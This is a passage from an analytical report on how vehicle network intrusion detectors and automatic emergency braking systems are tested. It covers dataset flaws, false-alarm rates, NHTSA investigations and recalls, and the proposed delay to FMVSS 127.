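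### Near copies in the training data

A detector can also score well because the test data is nearly the same as its training data. Suppose it classifies windows of ten successive messages, and a new window starts with every message. Neighbouring windows then share nine of their ten messages. If a tester picks 80% of the windows at random for training and tests on the rest, 96% of the test windows will have at least one direct neighbour in the training set. A high score is then weak evidence that the detector would work well on a different drive.

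The obvious remedy is to train and test on separate drives. Rajapaksha's training and attack recordings, for instance, were made more than four months apart, which makes his test more demanding than a random split of one recording.

### Recordings from a single vehicle

Each manufacturer assigns identifiers and encodes values in its own way, so a detector trained on one car's traffic may fail on another's. Lampe and Meng therefore supply four tests with each training set, one for each combination of known or unknown vehicle and known or unknown attacks.

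Newer cars may also resist the attacks that detectors score best on. The 2016 Silverado cut off Lampe and Meng's device when it sent too many forged frames too quickly, but the 2011 Impala rarely did.

Koltai and colleagues ran five kinds of detector on seven public datasets from seven vehicles and found that performance can vary significantly between datasets. Four earlier comparisons they list each used recordings from only one or two vehicles.

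A manufacturer could retrain a detector for each model, so failure on another maker's car isn't necessarily a fault in the detector. Even after retraining, if Khandelwal and Shreejith's detector used its Chevrolet Spark threshold on the Hyundai Sonata, every harmless window with 50 to 68 wrong bits would become a false alarm. The number of such windows can't be determined from the thresholds alone. A manufacturer would probably learn most from testing a second car of the same model with another driver and different equipment, in another season.

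### The can-sleuth audit

Kidmose, Kidmose and Meng (2025), in *can-sleuth*, tested sixteen machine-learning detectors on six datasets: Car Hacking, Survival Analysis (three cars, from the same laboratory as Car Hacking), version 1.5 of can-train-and-test, and three from a group called UNIMORE. They found three main differences:

- Car Hacking and Survival Analysis contain about a tenth as much data as can-train-and-test, which may be too little to train a complex model.
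- The UNIMORE datasets cannot reveal whether a detector has merely learned one type of vehicle, whereas can-train-and-test can.
- The training and test portions of the UNIMORE datasets may depend on each other, an effect that the audit examined separately.

The audit also measured the spread of the sixteen F1 scores on each dataset. The standard deviation was 0.24 on can-train-and-test, 0.23 on both Car Hacking and Survival Analysis, and between 0.18 and 0.21 on the UNIMORE datasets. It would be close to zero if every detector had scored around 0.99, so at least some did badly even on Car Hacking.

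Kidmose and colleagues take the wide spread in F1 scores as a sign that can-train-and-test separates good detectors from bad ones. The spread is weak evidence that it does so better than Car Hacking, because its standard deviation of 0.24 is barely higher than Car Hacking's 0.23. A standard deviation also doesn't show how many detectors failed, since fifteen detectors at 0.99 and one at 0.05 would also give about 0.23. The F1 score doesn't distinguish a detector with many false alarms from one with many misses. Two of the three auditors had also created can-train-and-test, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The larger amount of data and the tests on unknown vehicles are better reasons to prefer can-train-and-test.

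### A scoring error in a widely cited paper

Some high scores are wrong. Koltai and colleagues tried to reproduce a widely cited detector and found that its published table seemed to have swapped the true positives and the true negatives. They discovered the inconsistency only by rebuilding the method and recalculating the scores, and the original researchers confirmed it.

The swap can greatly inflate the F1 score when attacks are rare. In the invented test of 10,000 frames, exchanging the counts of caught attack frames (40) and correctly passed frames (9,860) raises the detector's F1 score from 0.44 to 0.995. Accuracy stays at 99%, so it doesn't reveal the mistake.

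### What FedLiTeCAN's scores leave out

*FedLiTeCAN* reports an average accuracy of 98.5% for its 0.40-megabyte detector on Car Hacking and the three Survival Analysis cars. The detector is a small transformer, a neural network that compares the messages in a window with one another, and it classifies ten messages at a time. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate or the hours of driving the test covered, and it includes no test with faulty or disturbed input.

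The false-alarm rate can still be calculated because the paper lists accuracy separately for normal traffic. Each class's accuracy matches the share of its windows that the detector labelled correctly, so the detector must have labelled the remaining normal windows as attacks. The last column assumes 2,000 windows a second, one for each new message on a busy bus.

| Recordings | Normal windows labelled as attacks | False alarms |
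|---|---|---|
| Car Hacking | 0.09% | About 2 a second |
| Hyundai Sonata | Under 0.005% | At most 1 every 10 seconds |
| Chevrolet Spark | 1.5% | 30 a second |
| Kia | 0.09% | About 2 a second |

The detector had also trained on labelled examples of the same attacks. The paper's comparison includes CAN-BERT, which trained only on normal traffic. On the Sonata recordings, CAN-BERT caught at least 99.6% of the attacks, but between 60% and 72% of its alarms were false. Although the two detectors differ in other ways, the gap suggests that a good part of the near-perfect score comes from training on the same attacks used in the test.

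The 99.996% figure comes from a version trained on Sonata data and tested on the attack classes in Car Hacking. The paper mentions no harmless traffic in this test, so the result provides no evidence about false alarms on unfamiliar traffic. The attacks weren't entirely new either, since both datasets include flooding and fuzzing.

The detector's speed is also uncertain, because the paper gives two figures that differ by a factor of ten. For a Jetson Nano, a small general-purpose computer, the paper reports 0.608 milliseconds per message but also 16,440 messages a second, or 0.061 milliseconds each. The figures for the other hardware differ by the same factor. The longer time may be for a window of ten messages and the shorter for a single message. If so, a detector that judges a new window after every message needs the longer time. A busy bus delivers a message every 0.5 milliseconds, so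 at 0.608 milliseconds per message the detector would fall steadily behind, and after one minute its alarms would come 13 seconds late.

The paper calls the detector about 40 times smaller than existing models, but the smallest competitor it lists takes up 688 kilobytes, only 1.7 times as much. The "Fed" in the name stands for federated learning, in which each car trains a model on its own data and shares only that model. With four cars, the federated version performed about 6.5% worse, so the 98.5% comes from a version trained on each dataset in one place.

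Poorly supported claims about speed and size are common in this field, according to Ghadi and Mohd.

### A trial in a moving car

Rajapaksha went further than most by connecting his detectors to the CAN-MIRGU car. The identifier and payload detectors ran on a Raspberry Pi, an inexpensive single-board computer, which received traffic through the car's central gateway. At first the pair needed 0.56 milliseconds per message, slightly more than the 0.5 milliseconds available, so a serious delay built up within minutes. He reduced the time to 0.44 milliseconds, partly by giving each identifier its own small autoencoder.

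The final system used 78% of the processor and 86 megabytes of memory, far more than you would expect from model sizes of 29 and 22 kilobytes. The 22 kilobytes must be the size of one autoencoder, because the weights of one take up at least 12 kilobytes. At 22 kilobytes each, all 56 would need about 1.2 megabytes. Rajapaksha did not run the detectors on a real control unit and leaves that to future work.

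During the live attacks, the system made a decision every 25 milliseconds, and alerts appeared almost at once. The live test did not produce detection rates, so Rajapaksha calculated them later on a laptop by running the same models on the recorded attacks. The thesis reports over 99% detection for 23 attacks. Its tables cover 29 attacks, and the payload detector alone exceeded 99% on 23 of them.

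The same tables give the share of harmless windows that each detector flagged. The averages below weight all 29 recordings equally. At 40 windows a second, a rate of 1% means 24 flagged windows a minute.

| Detector | Average false-alarm rate | Highest | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 6.1% | 15.6% | 147 |
| Identifier order, before retraining | 2.0% | 15.6% | 47 |
| Identifier order, after retraining | 0.6% | 5.2% | 15 |
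| Payload | 0.5% | 3.8% | 11 |

If the car raised an alarm whenever either the retrained identifier detector or the payload detector flagged a window, it would have between 15 and 26 false alarms a minute, depending on how often both flagged the same window. The flagged windows may cluster into fewer separate events, but the thesis does not count events. Even a rate rounded to 0.0% in the tables could mean one false alarm a minute.

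The highest rates in the last two rows come from the wiper attack. In the masquerade version, which deletes genuine messages during the attack, the identifier detector's false-alarm rate fell from 5.2% to 0.4% and the payload detector's from 3.8% to 0.5%, while the timing detector's stayed at 6.5%. This is puzzling because the deletions should not change the harmless parts of the recording, and the thesis does not explain the difference.

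All these rates come from less than 2.6 hours of recordings, including the attacks. That is enough to show that false alarms were frequent on this car at low speed, but not to estimate how they would vary with weather, drivers or motorway traffic.

### More driving, fewer false alarms

The two rows for the identifier detector show how unfamiliar driving affects false alarms. The detector first trained on four hours of driving from the opening week, then retrained on roughly ten more hours spread over the six weeks. After retraining, its average false-alarm rate fell from 2.0% to 0.6%, and it caught more attacks. But in one recording of a rarely sent message, false alarms rose from 0.1% to 1.9%.

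This tests more varied driving in the same car. Rajapaksha had access to only one vehicle and notes that the results may not carry over to other makes and models.

Rajapaksha also did not test the detectors on faulty but harmless equipment, and he acknowledges that they may mistake technical faults for attacks. He simulated five attacks that silence a control unit by deleting one identifier's messages from harmless recordings, and the payload detector flagged 100% of the affected windows in all five. A control unit with a loose plug would leave much the same gap, so the detector would presumably raise false alarms 40 times a second until someone fixed the plug.

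### Alarms in customers' cars

Very little public information exists about how often detectors raise alarms in customers' cars. PlaxidityX's figure that 80% of alarms are false is a commercial claim without published data. Even if it is correct, it does not show how often a driver should expect an alarm, because 80% of alarms could be false in a fleet with ten alarms a year or in one with ten million.

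The other 20% of alarms may not all come from attacks. Lampe and Meng wrote in 2023 that they knew of no attacks on cars outside research, although Koltai and colleagues cite a news report from April of that year about thieves who used forged CAN messages to steal cars. If attacks are rare, one alarm in five is unlikely to come from an attack unless false alarms are extremely rare too. The supplier may be counting alarms caused by faults, workshop equipment or owners' modifications as real events. If so, counting only attacks as real would raise the share of false alarms above 80%.

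## False braking in vehicles on the road

There is a large public record of automatic emergency braking in customers' cars, but almost none of intrusion detectors. Automatic emergency braking is also a detector, though it looks for obstacles rather than attacks. It uses a camera, a radar or both to estimate whether a collision is close, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. The four cases below involve faults and unfamiliar scenes, and none shows any sign of an attacker.

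Most of the evidence comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It publishes a short document when it opens, upgrades or closes a defect investigation, and manufacturers file a report with it for each recall.

### Tesla: slowing down on an empty road

In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that Teslas slowed sharply for no visible reason, which drivers called phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA and Tesla had received reports about 25,900 of them, or 3.7%.

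The braking occurred while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. NHTSA treats it as separate from emergency braking, which is active whether or not the driver uses those systems and sounds a warning when it intervenes. The case therefore concerns a related detector that decides when to slow down in normal driving.

In a typical complaint, the driver reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

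In mid-2021 Tesla switched from combining radar and cameras to using cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data "aligned with" the change. The switch could plausibly have caused this behaviour, because a car without radar has no second sensor to check against when its camera system misidentifies a shadow as an obstacle. But the switch presumably also brought new camera software, and NHTSA published no comparison of cars with and without radar, so the only evidence for a causal link is the match in timing.

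In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates intended to reduce false braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, although some drivers may have got used to the braking or given up reporting it.

NHTSA closed the case because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. It added that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety defect.

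### Daimler: two braking systems on the same trucks

The Daimler investigation has far fewer reports, but they are more serious. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. Of 347 reports, 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. NHTSA says only that the reports may relate to the alleged defect, so the reports do not establish that false braking caused those crashes.

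(The document's own table lists one fatal incident but zero fatalities. It also lists 11 injury incidents reported by Daimler with zero injuries, so the zeros probably stand for missing counts.)

According to Daimler, the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by five miles an hour. Even brief braking can be dangerous on a slippery road. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* describes a driver whose truck jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after a false activation and nearly hit the median. Land Line is the magazine of a truckers' association that opposes making these systems mandatory, so it has a reason to pick such stories.

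NHTSA found that three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system failed at similar rates. A rival system, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower claim rate on trucks of the same model and year. Differences between the trucks are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and false activations at Detroit Assurance's rate are probably avoidable on a heavy truck.

The comparison does not show that OnGuard is the better detector. A system that brakes later or less often would attract fewer complaints but might miss more real obstacles, and NHTSA gives no figures for crashes that either system prevented or failed to prevent. Fleets that chose OnGuard may also have driven on different roads.

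In October 2025, NHTSA upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a closer study of how often the false activations happen and how much harm they do. The case was still open in late November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*.

### Paccar: one wrong setting

In November 2026 Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* described a recall of more than 6,000 model year 2027 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks. Their radar software does not save its settings correctly and falls back on a default value for the radar's mounting position. The truck may then mistake a stationary or slow object in the left lane for one in its own path, and brake.

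This is the clearest real example of one input channel going out of distribution. The radar still measures distances and angles correctly, but one wrong number shifts every object sideways. The near side of a car in the next lane might be 2.6 metres from the truck's centre line. The truck is about 2.5 metres wide, so a shift of 1.4 metres towards the truck is enough to make the car appear to be in its path. A check for impossible values would not catch the error, because a car directly ahead is an ordinary reading. A camera image showing the car in its proper lane could reveal the mistake.

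Two details of the recall are puzzling. Land Line writes that the software places the radar too far to the left. In simple geometry, that would shift every object to the left too, moving cars in the left lane further out of the truck's path. Either the reported direction is reversed, or the software uses the setting in some less direct way. Paccar also estimates that only 0.1% of the recalled trucks, or about six, have the fault, yet it had already received eight warranty claims and eight reports. Some trucks may have led to more than one claim or report.

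A similar mistake can cause the opposite error, in which the brakes respond late. FleetOwner's *Recall Roundup* lists 55 utility vehicles at risk of this because Altec moved the front radar without recalibrating the braking system.

### Hyundai: braking too early

Hyundai's case is about where to set the threshold. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316*, submitted to NHTSA in May 2026, Hyundai recalls 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles because their front-camera software may brake earlier than the driver expects. Hyundai had received 376 reports in 18 months. In four of them, a vehicle following closely rear-ended the Hyundai, with four alleged injuries.

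Hyundai attributes the braking to camera software that is "conservatively tuned" to detect an imminent crash. There was usually something in front of the car, unlike when a car brakes for a shadow. The activation was false if the driver would have avoided the collision without it, but nobody can observe that after the car has braked.

The repair is a software update that changes when the brakes activate and at what distance from the vehicle ahead. Hyundai tested the update on tracks in California and South Korea but does not report how much later the brakes activate, or how many real collisions the system might no longer prevent.

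A short delay in braking can cause a collision. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² and stops just short of a stationary obstacle. If it had started braking 0.3 seconds later, it would have hit the obstacle at about 29 km/h. The retuning may still be right if the old software braked far earlier than necessary, but a count of complaints after the repair would show only whether false braking fell, not whether the car now brakes too late.

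Hyundai also estimates that 1% of the recalled vehicles, or about 4,200, have the defect, which is 11 times the number of reports. Because the fault is in shared software, the 1% may refer to the vehicles that Hyundai expects to show the problem. A copy of the recall record, *Forward collision avoidance system may activate brakes unexpectedly*, gives a slightly higher total of 423,062 vehicles and a completion rate of 29%.

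### What complaint counts can show

The percentages in this table are calculated from the reported counts.

| Case | Vehicles covered | Reports | Reports per vehicle | Reports with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 695,000 | 25,900 | 3.7% | None identified |
| Daimler | About 250,000 | 347 | 0.14% | 24 |
| Paccar | Over 6,000 | 8 | About 0.1% | Not given |
| Hyundai | 421,078 | 376 | 0.09% | 4 |

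These figures do not show that a Tesla brakes falsely 40 times as often as a Hyundai. Tesla's figure covers more than four years and Hyundai's covers 18 months. The Tesla total also counts vehicles, so a car that braked falsely fifty times counts once. Most importantly, nobody knows what share of drivers report a false activation. That share varies with how frightening the event was, how easy it is to report, and whether the driver has read about others with the same problem.

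NHTSA saw the effect of publicity in the Tesla complaints, which rose around the time of an earlier recall, the opening of the investigation, and the media coverage of both. The agency had 99 complaints at the end of 2021, 314 when it opened the investigation seven weeks later, and eventually 1,182. Some of that growth came from drivers hearing about the investigation rather than from cars braking more often.

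A rate also needs a measure of exposure, such as hours of driving. Suppose each of the 695,000 Teslas drove for 300 hours a year over four years, with one of the relevant systems always on. If each of the 25,900 vehicles with complaints had one false activation, and no others did, the rate would be one in about 32,000 hours. The same complaints would also be consistent with a rate of one in about 160 hours, if nine out of ten affected owners never complained and each affected vehicle had 20 false activations.

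Complaints are better evidence that the problem exists, since a few hundred matching descriptions show that it is not one driver's mistake. They can also point to a trigger, as they did with shadows, and they give a minimum for the harm. They allow a comparison between two systems when the vehicles are similar and drivers have the same reasons to complain, as with Detroit Assurance and OnGuard.

Crashes appear in 7% of the reports for Daimler and 1% of those for Hyundai. The share of all false activations that end in a crash is probably much lower for both, because owners are much more likely to report a false activation that ended in a crash than one that only startled them.

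Complaints contain even less information about misses. A driver who hits a stopped car may not know that the system should have braked, and an owner whose car never brakes falsely has no reason to complain. A regulator that relied only on complaints would push manufacturers towards systems that rarely intervene.

### Crashes prevented and false activations

The benefit of automatic braking is much larger than the recorded harm. A 2025 study by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data, found that the technology cuts crashes into the back of another vehicle by about half.

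NHTSA also estimated the effects of a stricter US standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which it issued in 2024. The standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to the agency's estimate in National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. A Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031* gives an estimated cost of $354 million a year and net benefits of $5.8 to $7.3 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. For scale, crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, according to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026).

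Hyundai's four alleged injuries can't be compared directly with the 24,000, because the four come from reports about a few models and the 24,000 is a forecast for almost every new car and light truck. It is fairer to ask how many false activations would cancel the benefit, which depends on how often one injures someone.

In Hyundai's reports the figure is 4 in 376, or one in 94. At that rate, about 2.3 million false activations a year would injure as many people as the standard is meant to protect. No collision was identified among the 25,900 vehicles in the Tesla reports, which suggests a rate below about one in 8,600. It would then take more than 200 million false activations a year to injure that many people.

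These two estimates are nearly a hundredfold apart, and neither comes from a representative sample. Hyundai's is probably too high, because crashes are more likely to be reported, and Tesla's concerns cruise control. No public source gives the number of false activations. The evidence strongly supports having automatic braking, at least for the kind of crash that PARTS studied, since measured crashes fell even with the effects of false activations included. The evidence is much weaker on whether a particular system brakes too readily.

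Obstacles that require emergency braking are rare, but attacks on a car's network are much rarer. An intrusion detector therefore needs stronger evidence than an obstacle detector to trigger emergency braking, under the rule that weighs the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed detections.

### How the rules test for false activation

FMVSS 127 requires a car to stop for other vehicles and pedestrians, and it includes two tests in which the car should not brake. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two stationary cars, one on each side of its lane. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

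Both scenes test known weaknesses. A flat metal plate reflects radar strongly even though a car can drive over it, and a vehicle beside the lane is easily mistaken for one in the lane, as the Paccar fault shows.

The 0.25 g limit allows some false braking, since a car slowing at that rate loses about 5.5 mph every second. A Tesla that lost 10 mph evenly over three seconds would have slowed at 0.15 g, which is below the limit, while one that lost 20 mph in a second would have slowed at 0.9 g. The tests do not apply to braking by cruise control, so they would not have covered the Tesla complaints. They also do not cover heavy trucks such as Daimler's and Paccar's. NHTSA (2023) proposed a separate braking standard for those, which has stalled.

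NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) discusses two alternatives to these tests. One would have required documents about the manufacturer's development process, and the other would have required vehicles to store data. The stored data could have shown how often each system brakes, which complaints do not show.

The United Nations rules, which apply in Europe and many other countries, rely more on the manufacturer's own safety case. UN Regulation No. 152, for cars and vans, requires systems to avoid emergency braking when the driver would not see a collision coming. The manufacturer must demonstrate this in an assessment of the system's design. For trucks and buses, the original version of UN Regulation No. 131 had a driving test much like the American one. The vehicle had to pass between two stationary cars 4.5 metres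 apart at 50 km/h without braking or giving a warning.

A design assessment can consider many more scenes than a track test, including shadows and curves with guardrails. But its result depends on what the manufacturer thought of and how hard the assessor questions the company, whereas anyone with a track and a steel plate can repeat the American test.

### The two-year delay

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the FMVSS 127 deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The extension is still a proposed rule with a 60-day comment period, although NHTSA's press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, presents it as settled.

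The agency's main reason is that current systems miss obstacles. In preliminary tests, model year 2025 vehicles had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Administrator Jonathan Morrison said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", whereas in 2024 NHTSA's deputy administrator had called it "mature enough" to require in all new cars. According to Land Line, the agency also warns in the proposal that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles in time, which would bar their sale.

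Carmakers have also raised the problem of false activations. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 to block the standard. Its president, John Bozzella, argues that unless the standard is substantially changed, it will make cars with automatic braking behave unpredictably and erratically. The group objects most to the requirement that a car avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h).

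The mechanism behind this complaint is sound. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the system must start braking 0.9 seconds before impact at 50 km/h and 1.7 seconds before impact at 100 km/h. The driver might still steer away in the extra time, and the obstacle covers fewer camera pixels because it is four times as far away. Braking earlier on weaker evidence tends to cause more false activations unless the sensors improve. Carmakers also have a financial interest, and Bozzella's statements in these reports include no measured rates of false activation.

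Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, health and insurance groups, calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. The hardware is widespread, but a system that works in daylight at city speeds may still fail the new tests. The preliminary results from 2025 cars are better evidence of whether cars can pass them.

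The November proposal also asks for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Two years earlier, NHTSA had responded to carmakers' petitions against the standard by making small corrections and denying their other requests.

### Can a few staged scenes bound a rare error?

A staged test is good at finding errors that happen often in the chosen scene. If a car brakes on half of its passes over a steel plate, the chance that it gets through ten passes without braking is about one in a thousand.

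A short test can easily miss rare errors. A car that crosses 50 steel plates a year and brakes falsely at 1% of them would do so about once every two years. It would have a 90% chance of completing ten test passes without braking. Ruling out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 passes without false braking, which is laborious but possible on a track.

Those 300 passes would still provide no evidence about shadows, overpasses or snow. Showing that false activations of any kind happen less than once in 300 hours would take 900 hours without one, or 648,000 five-second scenes that represent ordinary roads. Manufacturers also know the two official scenes in advance and can make sure their systems handle them, so a pass is weaker evidence of how they handle other scenes.

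Track tests are also done on vehicles in good working order. Paccar estimates that its radar fault affects only a few of the recalled trucks, so a test on one correctly configured truck would almost certainly have missed it.

Hyundai had received the first complaint by January 2025. Its staff reproduced the early braking on 19 June while monitoring company cars, and again a week later. They then collected data from customers' cars by radio link for several months before the track tests.

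Customers' cars are the only practical source of enough driving. If each recalled Hyundai drives for an hour a day, the fleet accumulates 900 hours of driving in about three minutes. It is hard to tell which activations were false, because a record that the brakes came on does not show whether anything was in the way. Camera images from the seconds before each activation would help, and so would a record of the accelerator, because drivers who see an empty road often press it to cancel the braking. Someone would also have to check a sample of activations by hand and count the crashes in which the system did not activate.
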